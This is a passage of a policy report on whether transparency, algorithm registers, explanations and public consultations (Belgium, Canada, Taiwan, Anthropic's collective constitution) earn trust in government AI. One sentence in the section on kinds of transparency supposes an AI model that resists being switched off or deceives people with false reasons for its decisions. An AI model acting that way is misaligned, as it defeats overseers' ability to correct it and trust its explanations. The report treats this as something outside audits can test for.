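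People afraid of surveillance wanted the government to write the rules for police AI, but the only alternative they were given was technology firms. They could not choose a court, a parliament or an independent regulator, any of which might suit someone who distrusts both the police and the companies. They also chose only who should write the rules, not whether the police should have the technology. The result is good evidence that people don't want companies to regulate themselves in policing, but weak evidence of how much police surveillance they would accept.

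A preference for safety over innovation also does not prove that promises of benefit fail. "Innovation" is an abstract goal that may mostly help companies, whereas a shorter wait for a benefit payment helps the person waiting. A government could promise better services without asking anyone to give up safety. The preference for safety is a bigger problem for governments that present safety rules as an obstacle, as the American government has. Proposals aimed at safety were clearly more popular even among Americans.

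Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than everyone else. Most senior civil servants and ministers belong to this group, so an argument that persuades their colleagues may work less well on the public.

A government that won more trust might also face more demand for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link in the seven countries they studied. But they asked only whether AI requires regulation, which is easier to agree with than a ban, and most people agreed whether or not they trusted their government. Neither study supports the idea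 that people who trust the government will want it to leave AI companies unregulated.

### What a campaign about benefits can do

Official campaigns mostly promise better services, growth or national success, but people already find some of these promises fairly believable. The OECD asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things with AI:

| Expected result of government AI | Share who were confident |
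|---|---|
| Services better suited to each person | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal data | 32% |

None of the six convinced a majority, and more than a third of people were not confident about any of them. In Britain the share was over 40 per cent. That leaves room to persuade people about benefits, but people have the most doubts about data, openness and fairness, which are also what people who fear surveillance care about, and a campaign about shorter queues doesn't address those doubts.

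The OECD also looked at which opinions about government went with optimism about government use of AI. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the most important. This correlation doesn't prove that better rules would make people more optimistic, since people who think well of their government may rate it highly on everything. But it fits the British experiment, in which trust fell sharply when people read about AI that nobody could control.

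Better services may well raise trust if governments deliver them. In the OECD's data, satisfaction with administrative services was associated with about 5 percentage points more trust in the civil service. This supports improving services rather than advertising them. The goodwill may not spread very far, though. Biały and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in Japan in which people trusted government chatbots more for simple, structured services than for others.

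Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about AI's benefits, but those people rated what AI might do, not how much they trusted a government that used it. The results therefore can't show whether campaigns promising such benefits raise trust in government.

A campaign that mentions only benefits is also easy to undermine. In the British experiment, one paragraph about a risk lowered trust by more than the benefits had raised it, and a government can't stop journalists or opponents from bringing up such risks. If the government hasn't already mentioned the risk, it may seem to have been hiding it. The experiment did not test whether people would react better if the government raised the risk first and explained what it had done about it.

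## Whether transparency about government AI earns trust

A government that publishes the risks of its AI is harder to accuse of hiding them. People also say they want openness. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 survey in Portugal in which transparency and strong regulation ranked as most important for building trust in AI in public administration. In experiments, though, openness sometimes raises trust and sometimes lowers it, depending largely on what people learn.

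### Four kinds of transparency

"Transparency" can mean at least four things, which do not help equally against the two fears:

| What the government does | Example | Which fear it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Says that it uses AI | A tax office's chatbot tells callers it is not a person | Neither by much, though it lets people start asking questions |
| Publishes how a system works | A public list gives each system's purpose and data | Surveillance fear, if the list includes the police |
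| Explains a single decision | A letter tells a visa applicant why officials refused her | Surveillance fear, among people a system has judged |
| Opens a system to outside audit | Inspectors test the system and read its logs | Both |

Transparency is less able to address fears of an AI takeover than fears of surveillance. People who know what data a chatbot uses still don't know whether its model would resist being switched off, and a model that deceives people could also give false reasons for its decisions. Outsiders who test the model can at least look for such behaviour, which is why Amodei's proposal relies on them. Audits also matter for surveillance, because officials who abuse a system are unlikely to describe the abuse in a public list.

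### What a public record contains

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems a government uses, with their purpose, data and oversight. Britain's register uses a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, with a short summary for the general public and a much longer part for specialists, which has filled eight spreadsheet sheets since May 2025. The UK government intends the longer part for civil society, journalists, academics and other public bodies (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2021). Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the data, the underlying technology, risk management and the role of trained staff.

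An OECD database entry, also titled *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, describes a tool that Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority uses. Even this short description answers several of the questions in a record:

| Part of the record | What a reader learns about the fraud tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose | It drafts fraud risk assessments |
| Users | The authority and outside teams that work with it |
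| Technology | Large language models of the GPT type |
| Data | A defined set of source documents |
| Role of staff | The tool only writes drafts, so a person presumably finishes them |
| Risks | Nothing yet; this is left to the full record |

Public records of government AI tools help a journalist who wants to know where the government uses language models. They are less useful to someone who wonders whether a computer flagged her benefit claim, because she would have to know which agency's tool to look up. Agencies also write the records themselves, so a record gives an agency's description of its system rather than a test of it.

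Britain made transparency records compulsory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies in 2025. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, agencies had published 125 of them by April 2026. Departments had met a target to publish a record for every relevant tool identified by March 2025, but the target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool a department had overlooked.

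The Dutch national register is about ten times as large. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026) reports more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 public bodies in April, and the interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 by the end of the year. Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities in the world to set up public registers. A city's register covers only the systems the city runs, so residents can't use it to look up those used by the national police or the tax office. Amsterdam merged its register into the national one in January 2025, which saved money and gave people one place to search.

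The Dutch total doesn't prove that the Netherlands is ten times as open, because Britain requires records only from central government, while the Dutch register also includes local governments. The Dutch register lists, on average, fewer than three algorithms per organisation. Most of these organisations may use very few, or many entries may be missing. The ministry has asked government auditors to find out how consistently organisations fill in their entries.

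A register can do some good even if few people read it. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights, argues that publishing how an algorithm works pushes an organisation to keep checking it. That benefit depends on officials taking the task seriously. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or contained little of substance.

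### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of this openness into a legal duty, but the EU has postponed much of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The position in early December 2026 was:

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and label deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
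| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Register high-risk systems in an EU database | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Meet the main requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as policing and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| Meet them for AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
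| Bring public authorities' older high-risk systems into line | By 2 August 2030 |

The EU gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. But people whose welfare cases are assessed using AI will have to wait longer for protection, and systems already in use by an agency could be exempt from the main requirements until 2030.

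The database is the closest thing to an EU-wide register. The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) requires companies to register a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, and requires public authorities to register their use of one. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists this duty as formally applicable since August. However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the database is unlikely to be complete before December 2027.

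Companies must also register systems that fall into a high-risk area but that they have judged not to be high-risk, for example because the system does only a narrow clerical task. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that the Parliament and the member states refused but simplified the form, so companies no longer have to summarize why they think a system is not high-risk. Regulators can still ask for the full reasoning, but journalists and campaigners who suspect that a company has wrongly exempted itself will have less information to check.

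### Access or explanation

Registers give people access to information about a system, but someone who has lost a benefit mostly wants to know why. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested whether trust depends more on the algorithm being open to inspection or on people getting an explanation of its decision. The experiment varied both factors in two invented cases. The government either refused a visa, a decision that leaves officials little room for judgement, or suspected someone of welfare fraud, which leaves them a lot.

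Explanation had the bigger effect. It raised trust in the algorithm and partly raised trust in the official who made the decision. But the effects of transparency differed between the two cases, so an explanation that reassures visa applicants may not reassure people suspected of fraud, whose case is closer to surveillance.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. They also found that explanation raised trust, but found that access mattered too. FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The benefit of explanation therefore looks fairly solid, but it is less clear that access adds little.

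*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two Dutch experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, that used a mock version of a real police system for making recommendations to citizens. In the first, some participants read an explanation of how the system worked, the reason for its recommendation, or both. All three versions raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. This is encouraging for police who want to help the public through a website, but a system that advises people is much less threatening than one that watches them.

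*Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes Finnish survey experiments on automated decisions in child protection, with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior administrators. Both groups considered the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human had discretion over the outcome. The effects were larger among the administrators, so officials who judge by their own reactions may expect too much of a transparency policy.

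These experiments suggest that a government should put at least as much effort into its decision letters as into its register. An article in Regions on Espoo, Copenhagen and Amsterdam recommends both, along with a clear route for complaints. It draws on policy documents, not measurements of trust, but its advice is sensible because an explanation is of limited use to someone who can't act on it.

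### When more detail backfires

Explanations can also give people too much information. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient and careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned some people to see only their final grade, some to also see a paragraph on how the algorithm had adjusted it, and some to see that paragraph plus the original grades and the adjustments.

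Everyone had also graded their own essay, so Kizilcec could tell who had expected a better result. The table shows average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| What people saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among people who saw only a grade, those whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared when people also received an explanation, but returned when they were given extra figures as well. Kizilcec suggests that the figures either confused people or shifted their attention from the fair procedure back to the disappointing grade. Among people who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not clearly change with the amount of information.

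Governments often deal with disappointed people, so the result is relevant to decisions such as refusing a visa or rejecting a claim. But the evidence is limited, because the 103 participants were split into six groups, leaving about 17 people behind each average in the table, and a low essay grade is a mild disappointment compared with losing a benefit.

The wording of the successful explanation is a little troubling because it told people that the system used an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which most of them could hardly have checked. They may have trusted the grade more because the procedure sounded fair and scientific. A government could use the same effect to win trust in a bad system by describing it impressively.

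Kizilcec's result does not justify keeping the details secret. Someone who has just received a refusal may need a short explanation, while a researcher looking for bias needs the figures. The British template's two parts suit these different needs quite well, provided that the longer part is actually included.

### When admitting to AI lowers trust

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged someone who did or did not disclose using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less after a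 similar disclosure.

Softer disclosures, such as saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had checked the result, still lowered trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann explain the loss in terms of legitimacy, people's sense that someone is doing a job properly. The follow-up paper *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* reports another experiment, which linked disclosure to doubts about whether the work was typical, committed and authentic.

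The cases come from classrooms, offices and investment funds, so they may not apply to government. People don't expect a tax assessment to be authentic, though they do expect an official to take their case seriously. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the British experiment on taxes, welfare and bail, found that trust fell only when people also read about a risk. Disclosure may therefore reduce trust less when people can see what they gain from the AI.

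Van Buren County in Michigan, which uses AI to help draft reports, analyse data and manage public communications, discussed the trust penalty for disclosing AI use in *The AI Transparency Trap*, published on its website. Hiding the use of AI to avoid that penalty would be risky, because Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed it. Journalists, courts, opposition politicians and government staff all scrutinise what governments do, so a government is more likely than a graphic designer to be found out.

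The loss of trust from disclosing AI use may also shrink as AI becomes more common and more reliable. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves that question open.

### Why lower trust can be the right result

In all of these experiments, more trust counts as the better outcome, but O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness gives a reason to disagree. Suppose two welfare agencies use AI to look for fraud. One wrongly accuses 1 in 1,000 honest claimants and the other 1 in 20. If neither publishes its error rate, people will probably trust them about equally. If both publish their rates and people trust the second agency much less, average trust may fall, but people will know which agency's accusations to challenge.

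The same reasoning applies to a doctor who admits that a drug company pays her. Glessmer (2025), in notes on Schilke and Reimann's work, mentions the parallel with declaring a conflict of interest. Patients who hear this may trust the doctor less, and some of them should, but they would be worse off if she had said nothing.

This defence works only if the disclosure helps people tell good systems from bad ones. "We use AI" doesn't, because careful and careless agencies can both truthfully say it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed using AI lost trust even when a human had checked the work, although that check is a reason to trust them more than someone who skipped it. Error rates, the share of appeals that succeed and the findings of outside auditors are much better guides.

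Increased trust can also be misplaced. The Dutch police study found that any explanation raised trust, but it varied only the explanations, not the quality of the recommendations. A better test would vary both and check whether transparency made people trust the good system more and the bad one less. Until someone runs such a test on a government system, the stronger argument for openness is that people can use the information. A claimant who knows why an algorithm flagged her can point out that it used the wrong income.

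### The systems that registers leave out

Critics can argue that public registers of government AI cover the wrong systems. People worried about surveillance fear police cameras and intelligence agencies, not a program that drafts fraud assessments, and the law lets governments keep many of the systems they fear off the registers.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows agencies to withhold information that could prejudice law enforcement, endanger people, harm commercial interests or help someone cheat the system. It only encourages bodies outside central government, including local police forces, to publish records. Under *Article 49, EU AI Act* (2024), entries for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted part of the EU's database that only the Commission and certain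 national authorities can see. Even there, companies don't have to describe the data a system uses or its operating logic. The Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

Some secrecy is justified, because a fraudster who knows which pattern triggers a check can avoid it, and a suspect who knows he is on a watchlist can stay away from the cameras. But the same secrecy can hide a system's mistakes. Ahmad Zaidan could not have learned from a register that exempts such systems that the NSA's program had given him a high score.

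Other institutions can see some of what the public can't. The Omnibus confirms that fundamental rights bodies can demand documents about an AI system if their work requires it, though they must go through the authority that supervises the market. The OECD notes that Spain requires audits of the algorithms in its justice system. Courts can force governments to give reasons, and Anthropic's lawsuit put on the public record what the Department of War had agreed to and what it later demanded. Legislatures can question officials behind closed doors and cut off a programme's funding.

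These checks do less to earn public trust if the overseers must also keep quiet. American judges and members of Congress knew about the NSA's collection of phone records before 2013, but most citizens learned of it from Snowden. Secret oversight may make an agency more trustworthy, but it gives outsiders little evidence of this. They have to trust the overseers instead, and people who already distrust the state may be unwilling to do that.

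Governments could close part of the gap by publishing more about secret systems without revealing their targets. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation notes that the first six British transparency reports included some from police forces, so police can publish such reports. In the London railway trial, people could learn how the police set up the system and how little it found, without anyone naming a person on the watchlist.

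## Whether public participation in AI decisions earns trust

Algorithm registers show people what their government has already decided. Some governments also ask the public before deciding, hoping that people who have had a say will trust the result. Taking part could restore some of the sense of control people lose when officials hand decisions to AI. Participants often feel better about AI afterwards, but there is little sign that they trust their government more, and the rest of the public may never hear about the consultation.

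### Assemblies and open consultations

In a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, while it was chairing the meetings of EU ministers. The official account, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the steps:

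1. The organisers posted invitations to 16,200 randomly selected people, and 1,170 of them (7 per cent) volunteered.
2. They drew 60 of the volunteers by lot, balancing the panel on traits such as region, sex and education. They deliberately included extra young people, many of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time.
3. On the first weekend, the panel saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and questioned experts.
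4. On the second, small groups discussed what they did and did not want from AI in areas such as health, work and defence.
5. On the third, the panel wrote nine messages and voted on each one.
6. At a ceremony in May, the Belgian government, European institutions, companies and civil society groups responded.

Each member received €320, and the organisers arranged childcare for those who needed it. Only three people dropped out. A lottery doesn't produce a perfect cross-section, though, because people can ignore the invitation. The organisers wanted 7 per cent of the panel to have no more than a primary education, but only 3 per cent did.

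By contrast, anyone can answer an open consultation, such as the one Canada held on its AI strategy in October 2025. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the summary by the department in charge, reports that about 11,300 participants gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions. This was the largest consultation in the department's history, but even a large group of volunteers can be unrepresentative. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35 per cent worked in information technology. Of the 3,146 who answered a question about age, only 5 per cent were 65 or older.

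| | Belgium's panel | Canada's consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 60 people drawn by lot | About 11,300 volunteers |
| Time allowed | Three weekends of meetings | One month to send in answers |
| Discussion among participants | Yes | No |
| Who wrote the conclusions | The participants | Officials, with help from AI |

The last row matters most for trust. Belgium's panel could reject a sentence it disliked, whereas Canadians who answered the survey had to rely on officials to describe their views fairly.

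### What Belgium's panel changed

The panel wanted AI to help people at work without replacing them. It also wanted a human involved throughout any risky decision, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan, and not just to approve the result at the end. The panel also called for global agreements on AI and action on deepfakes. According to an announcement on the Brussels Press Club website, its concerns about deepfakes and the environment went beyond what the EU's AI Act covered.

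The panel came too late to change the Act, because EU negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the panel's first weekend. The Belgian government described the panel as a source of inspiration for the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029. That is a very modest goal, and it is almost impossible to check whether the panel met it.

Petit and Oleart (2026) are much harsher in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They attended all three weekends of the panel and concluded that it mainly served to build support for existing EU policy. They call this "citizenwashing", when an institution appears to involve the public without seriously considering what people say. They cite no law that changed because of the panel.

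Petit and Oleart object mainly to who informed the panel. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but the critics they would have expected, such as trade unions and digital rights groups, were missing. The organisers also told Petit and Oleart that they had changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend because members had been so critical of AI early on.

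Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking small groups, and their firm belief that large technology companies have too much influence over EU policy shapes how they interpret what they saw. They also accept that a panel may agree with existing policy for good reasons. But the change of speakers is a serious problem even for readers who don't share their belief, because organisers who adjust the evidence when people reach an unwelcome opinion can't treat the final opinion as independent.

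### What Canada did with the answers

The Canadian government used several AI models to sort the answers into themes, and people then checked the results. Its summary lists many opinions but not how many people held each one. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to fill this gap by counting keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and words about harms in 34.6 per cent. This measure is rough, since it counts "privacy" as a sign of concern even if the writer thought the risk was exaggerated, but it suggests that the public was more evenly divided than readers could tell from the summary.

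The government also asked 28 experts for advice. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) argues that the government's summary of their 32 reports hid their disagreements. For example, some experts wanted quick regulation and others feared that broad rules would hold back Canadian companies, but the summary presented trust as a goal they all shared. Geist, a law professor, also used AI to summarise the reports, so his version could contain errors too, but anyone can check it against the reports, which the government published.

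Other critics objected to the consultation itself. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa points out that a one-month deadline favours people with time and money. The government added a Black member to its expert group only after Black scholars complained that it had none. More than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter of protest, and in January 2026 campaigners opened a rival People's Consultation on AI. ICLMG, a Canadian civil liberties coalition, complained in *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* that the official questions put economic benefits ahead of harms.

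Canada's AI strategy came out on 4 June 2026. *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) describes a plan centred on jobs, wider use of AI and national control of the technology. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) adds that the plan emphasises education and promises to protect workers and children, but gives few details or dates.

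Many respondents asked for education and national control, so the government can say that it listened. But its questions already covered both subjects, and it might have written much the same strategy without consulting anyone. To show that the consultation mattered, it would have to name something it changed because of the answers.

### How Polis finds agreement

An assembly has to be small enough for people to talk, while a consultation can produce more text than officials can read. Polis, an online tool that Taiwan has used to consult the public, avoids both problems by having people vote on short statements. They can agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements of their own for others to vote on. The software compares everyone's votes and puts people who vote alike into the same group. It then ranks the statements by how well they do across all the groups:

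$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g}{2 + N_g}$$

Here *A* is the number of people in group *g* who agreed with the statement, and *N* is the number who voted on it. Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of that group would agree, and the large symbol means the software multiplies the fractions together. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the charity behind Polis, explains that the extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone has voted and keep the first few votes from having too much effect.

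Suppose that Polis has found one group of 98 people and another of 18, and that everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group of 98 | Group of 18 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 94 agree: 95/100 = 0.95 | 6 agree: 7/20 = 0.35 | 100 of 116 (86%) | 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.33 |
| Statement B | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 13 agree: 14/20 = 0.70 | 82 of 116 (71%) | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

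Statement B ranks higher even though fewer people agree with it, because most of the small group dislikes statement A. Multiplying the fractions prevents a large group from overcoming a small group's opposition just by outvoting it.

The result depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 116 people in a single group, statement A would score 0.86 and statement B 0.70, which reverses their order. The formula also protects only minorities whose votes differ often enough for the software to place them in a separate group. Disabled people, for example, might agree with one another about accessibility but be spread across both groups because they disagree about other issues.

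Polis is therefore good at finding common ground but can't settle a dispute. If one group trusts the police and another doesn't, statements for and against facial recognition will both score badly. Officials who read only the highest-scoring statements could miss the disagreement they most need to know about.

### Taiwan's assembly on online information

For an assembly in March 2024, Taiwan's government used a different tool, a Stanford University platform for small-group discussions. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said the aim was to respond to fraudulent advertisements made with AI. The official topic was the broader question of how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information.

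Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. In the assembly itself, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups. The organisers matched them to the population on age, sex and region, but about 88 per cent had a college education or more, and the organisers had deliberately recruited some digital professionals. Tang has nonetheless described the participants as statistically the same as the wider population.

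People's opinions became more mixed after the discussion. The share who expected AI to have a positive effect on their personal lives rose by about 15 percentage points to 72 per cent, while the share who expected a negative effect rose by about 12 points to 29 per cent. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent. The ministry doesn't explain the fall, but perhaps people heard good arguments against full disclosure, such as the risk of helping fraudsters.

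The ministry followed up quickly, meeting in April with international technology companies, which welcomed the idea of submitting their language models to a government testing centre. It also linked the assembly to an anti-fraud bill that would require platforms to keep out fraudulent advertisements and disclose when an advertisement uses a deepfake of a person. The bill became law later that year.

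Taiwan thus has a better claim than Belgium or Canada to have turned public discussion into policy. But the ministry says only that the assembly's conclusions correspond to the bill, which the cabinet had already proposed. The assembly may have strengthened the case for a law the government wanted anyway.

### Letting the public write rules for a model

Companies can consult the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model learns to follow when choosing between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 people used Polis to propose and vote on principles, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

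The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they thought irrelevant, which left 275. They took the statements with the highest scores across the two opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

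Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social traits tested. It was also more willing to answer some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused.

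This is the clearest case of public input changing an AI system, because the two models were otherwise identical. The public's model was only an experiment, but Anthropic later added one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, released in March 2024. The company still decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the project as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. That warning is partly right. The Polis formula stops the larger opinion group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it gives no such protection to people who disagree with most of their own group.

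The researchers' choices also mattered. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution would not give the model any way to report a crime. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it meant the public did not get to decide whether an AI should report its users, a question that worries people who fear surveillance.

### Do participants trust the government more?

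The Belgian organisers gave the panel the same questionnaire at the beginning and the end. The scores run from 1 to 5:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| People drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

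Members came to trust AI and citizens' panels much more, but their trust in government hardly changed. With only 60 people, changes of 0.1 are too small to be meaningful. The organisers did not question a similar group of non-participants, so they can't rule out other causes for the larger changes, though Belgians in general are unlikely to have come to trust AI so much more in two months.

It is less clear that the rise in trust was a good thing. The panel saw 15 demonstrations of AI, and the organisers brought in different speakers when members seemed too negative. Trust gained this way may not be what O'Neill would call well placed. Members also became much less likely to see AI as a threat to employment (the average score fell from 2.9 to 1.5), even though they warned in their own report of a threat to many professions.

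Participants in Taiwan became more aware of both the benefits and the harms, which shows that more information need not push opinion in one direction. That may be a healthier outcome than the Belgian one, but a government that had hoped for reassurance would probably be disappointed.

### Does anyone else notice?

A panel of 60 people can affect national opinion only if other people hear about it. The Belgian organisers invited journalists every weekend, but very few came, so most Belgians had no chance to share whatever the panel's members gained from the experience. The members wrote that they were surprised by how little interest the media took.

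People who do hear about an assembly may react badly if the government ignores it. Van Dijk and Lefevere tested this in a Belgian survey experiment on assemblies in general, not on AI (*Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, 2023). Compared with when politicians decided alone, people expressed more political support when the government adopted all of an assembly's recommendations and less when it rejected them. A government that isn't prepared to change anything may therefore do better not to hold an assembly.

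No comparable experiment has followed a real assembly on AI. A Swiss project came close to making one possible in 2025, when the EPFL AI Center, part of a technology university in Lausanne, surveyed people in French-speaking Switzerland about AI and then held a four-day assembly for the region. If researchers surveyed the same people again, they could compare those who had heard of the assembly with those who hadn't. The centre addressed the assembly's proposals to political authorities, who are free to ignore them.

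### Advice without power

Some critics think assemblies have too much influence, and that a few dozen unelected people should not make decisions for everyone else. Democracy Technologies, a website about digital participation, replies that most assemblies only advise. Maarten Demarsin, an organiser of the Belgian panel, likewise said it was not meant to replace legislators.

Leaving the final decision to governments answers the critics who worry about unelected power, but it supports those who think public participation is for show. Governments can partly satisfy both by also promising in advance to answer each recommendation in writing, with reasons for any they reject. Belgium's panel asked for something like this when it wrote that its members had done their bit and now expected decision makers to do theirs.

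### Questions that governments leave out

People who fear surveillance complain more specifically that governments don't ask about the systems they fear. None of the eight themes in Canada's consultation was state surveillance, and the one on security was mostly about protecting Canada from attack. ICLMG (2026) raised surveillance and the profiling of individuals in its submission to the rival consultation, whose organisers forwarded the submissions to the government. Taiwan's assembly was about online platforms, and Anthropic's project was about how a chatbot should answer, not which agencies should be allowed to use it.

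Belgium did better on this point. Its panel chose its own themes, including defence and security, and insisted that humans remain responsible for what machines do in war. But Petit and Oleart report that when a member observed that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine and never Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator cut the member off and moved on to someone else. An expert later addressed the subject briefly.

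Organisers can fairly reply that three weekends are too short to cover everything and that they can't show secret military systems to a panel. Neither reason applies to police cameras, which people can see in the street. Sceptics would learn more about a government's intentions from an assembly on when the police may scan faces than from another one on AI in general. Many people also find it hard to describe a good future with AI, and a question about face scanning would be easier to answer.

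### When AI runs the discussion

Governments increasingly use AI to manage public participation. In Belgium, AI transcribed and summarised some of the discussions. The organisers found that the summaries largely matched the notes taken by human facilitators, but Petit and Oleart call the test unsuccessful. They may be judging different parts of the test, since recordings from laptops on the tables were often unusable, while those from the room's microphones worked well.

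Using AI to help run a public assembly on AI could keep away the people whose fears the government needs to hear. In a German survey experiment, people were less willing to join a discussion if they learned that AI would help run it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among people who saw AI as risky.

Tang answers that in Taiwan "AI only facilitates". The software divided up speaking time and encouraged quiet members to talk, but people had to persuade the others in their group before an idea went any further. This limit seems sensible because participants can see when the software treats someone unfairly, while it is much harder to notice an AI model leaving an opinion out of a summary.

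Canadian officials aimed for their system to sort at least 90 per cent of answers correctly. Random mistakes would hardly affect the overall picture, but if the models tended to misread unusual opinions, those opinions could disappear from it. Scassa credits the government for publishing the raw answers along with the experts' reports, and thinks this should become standard practice. Publishing the answers allowed BetaKit to do its own count without a freedom of information request, and allows participants to check whether the summary reflects what they wrote.
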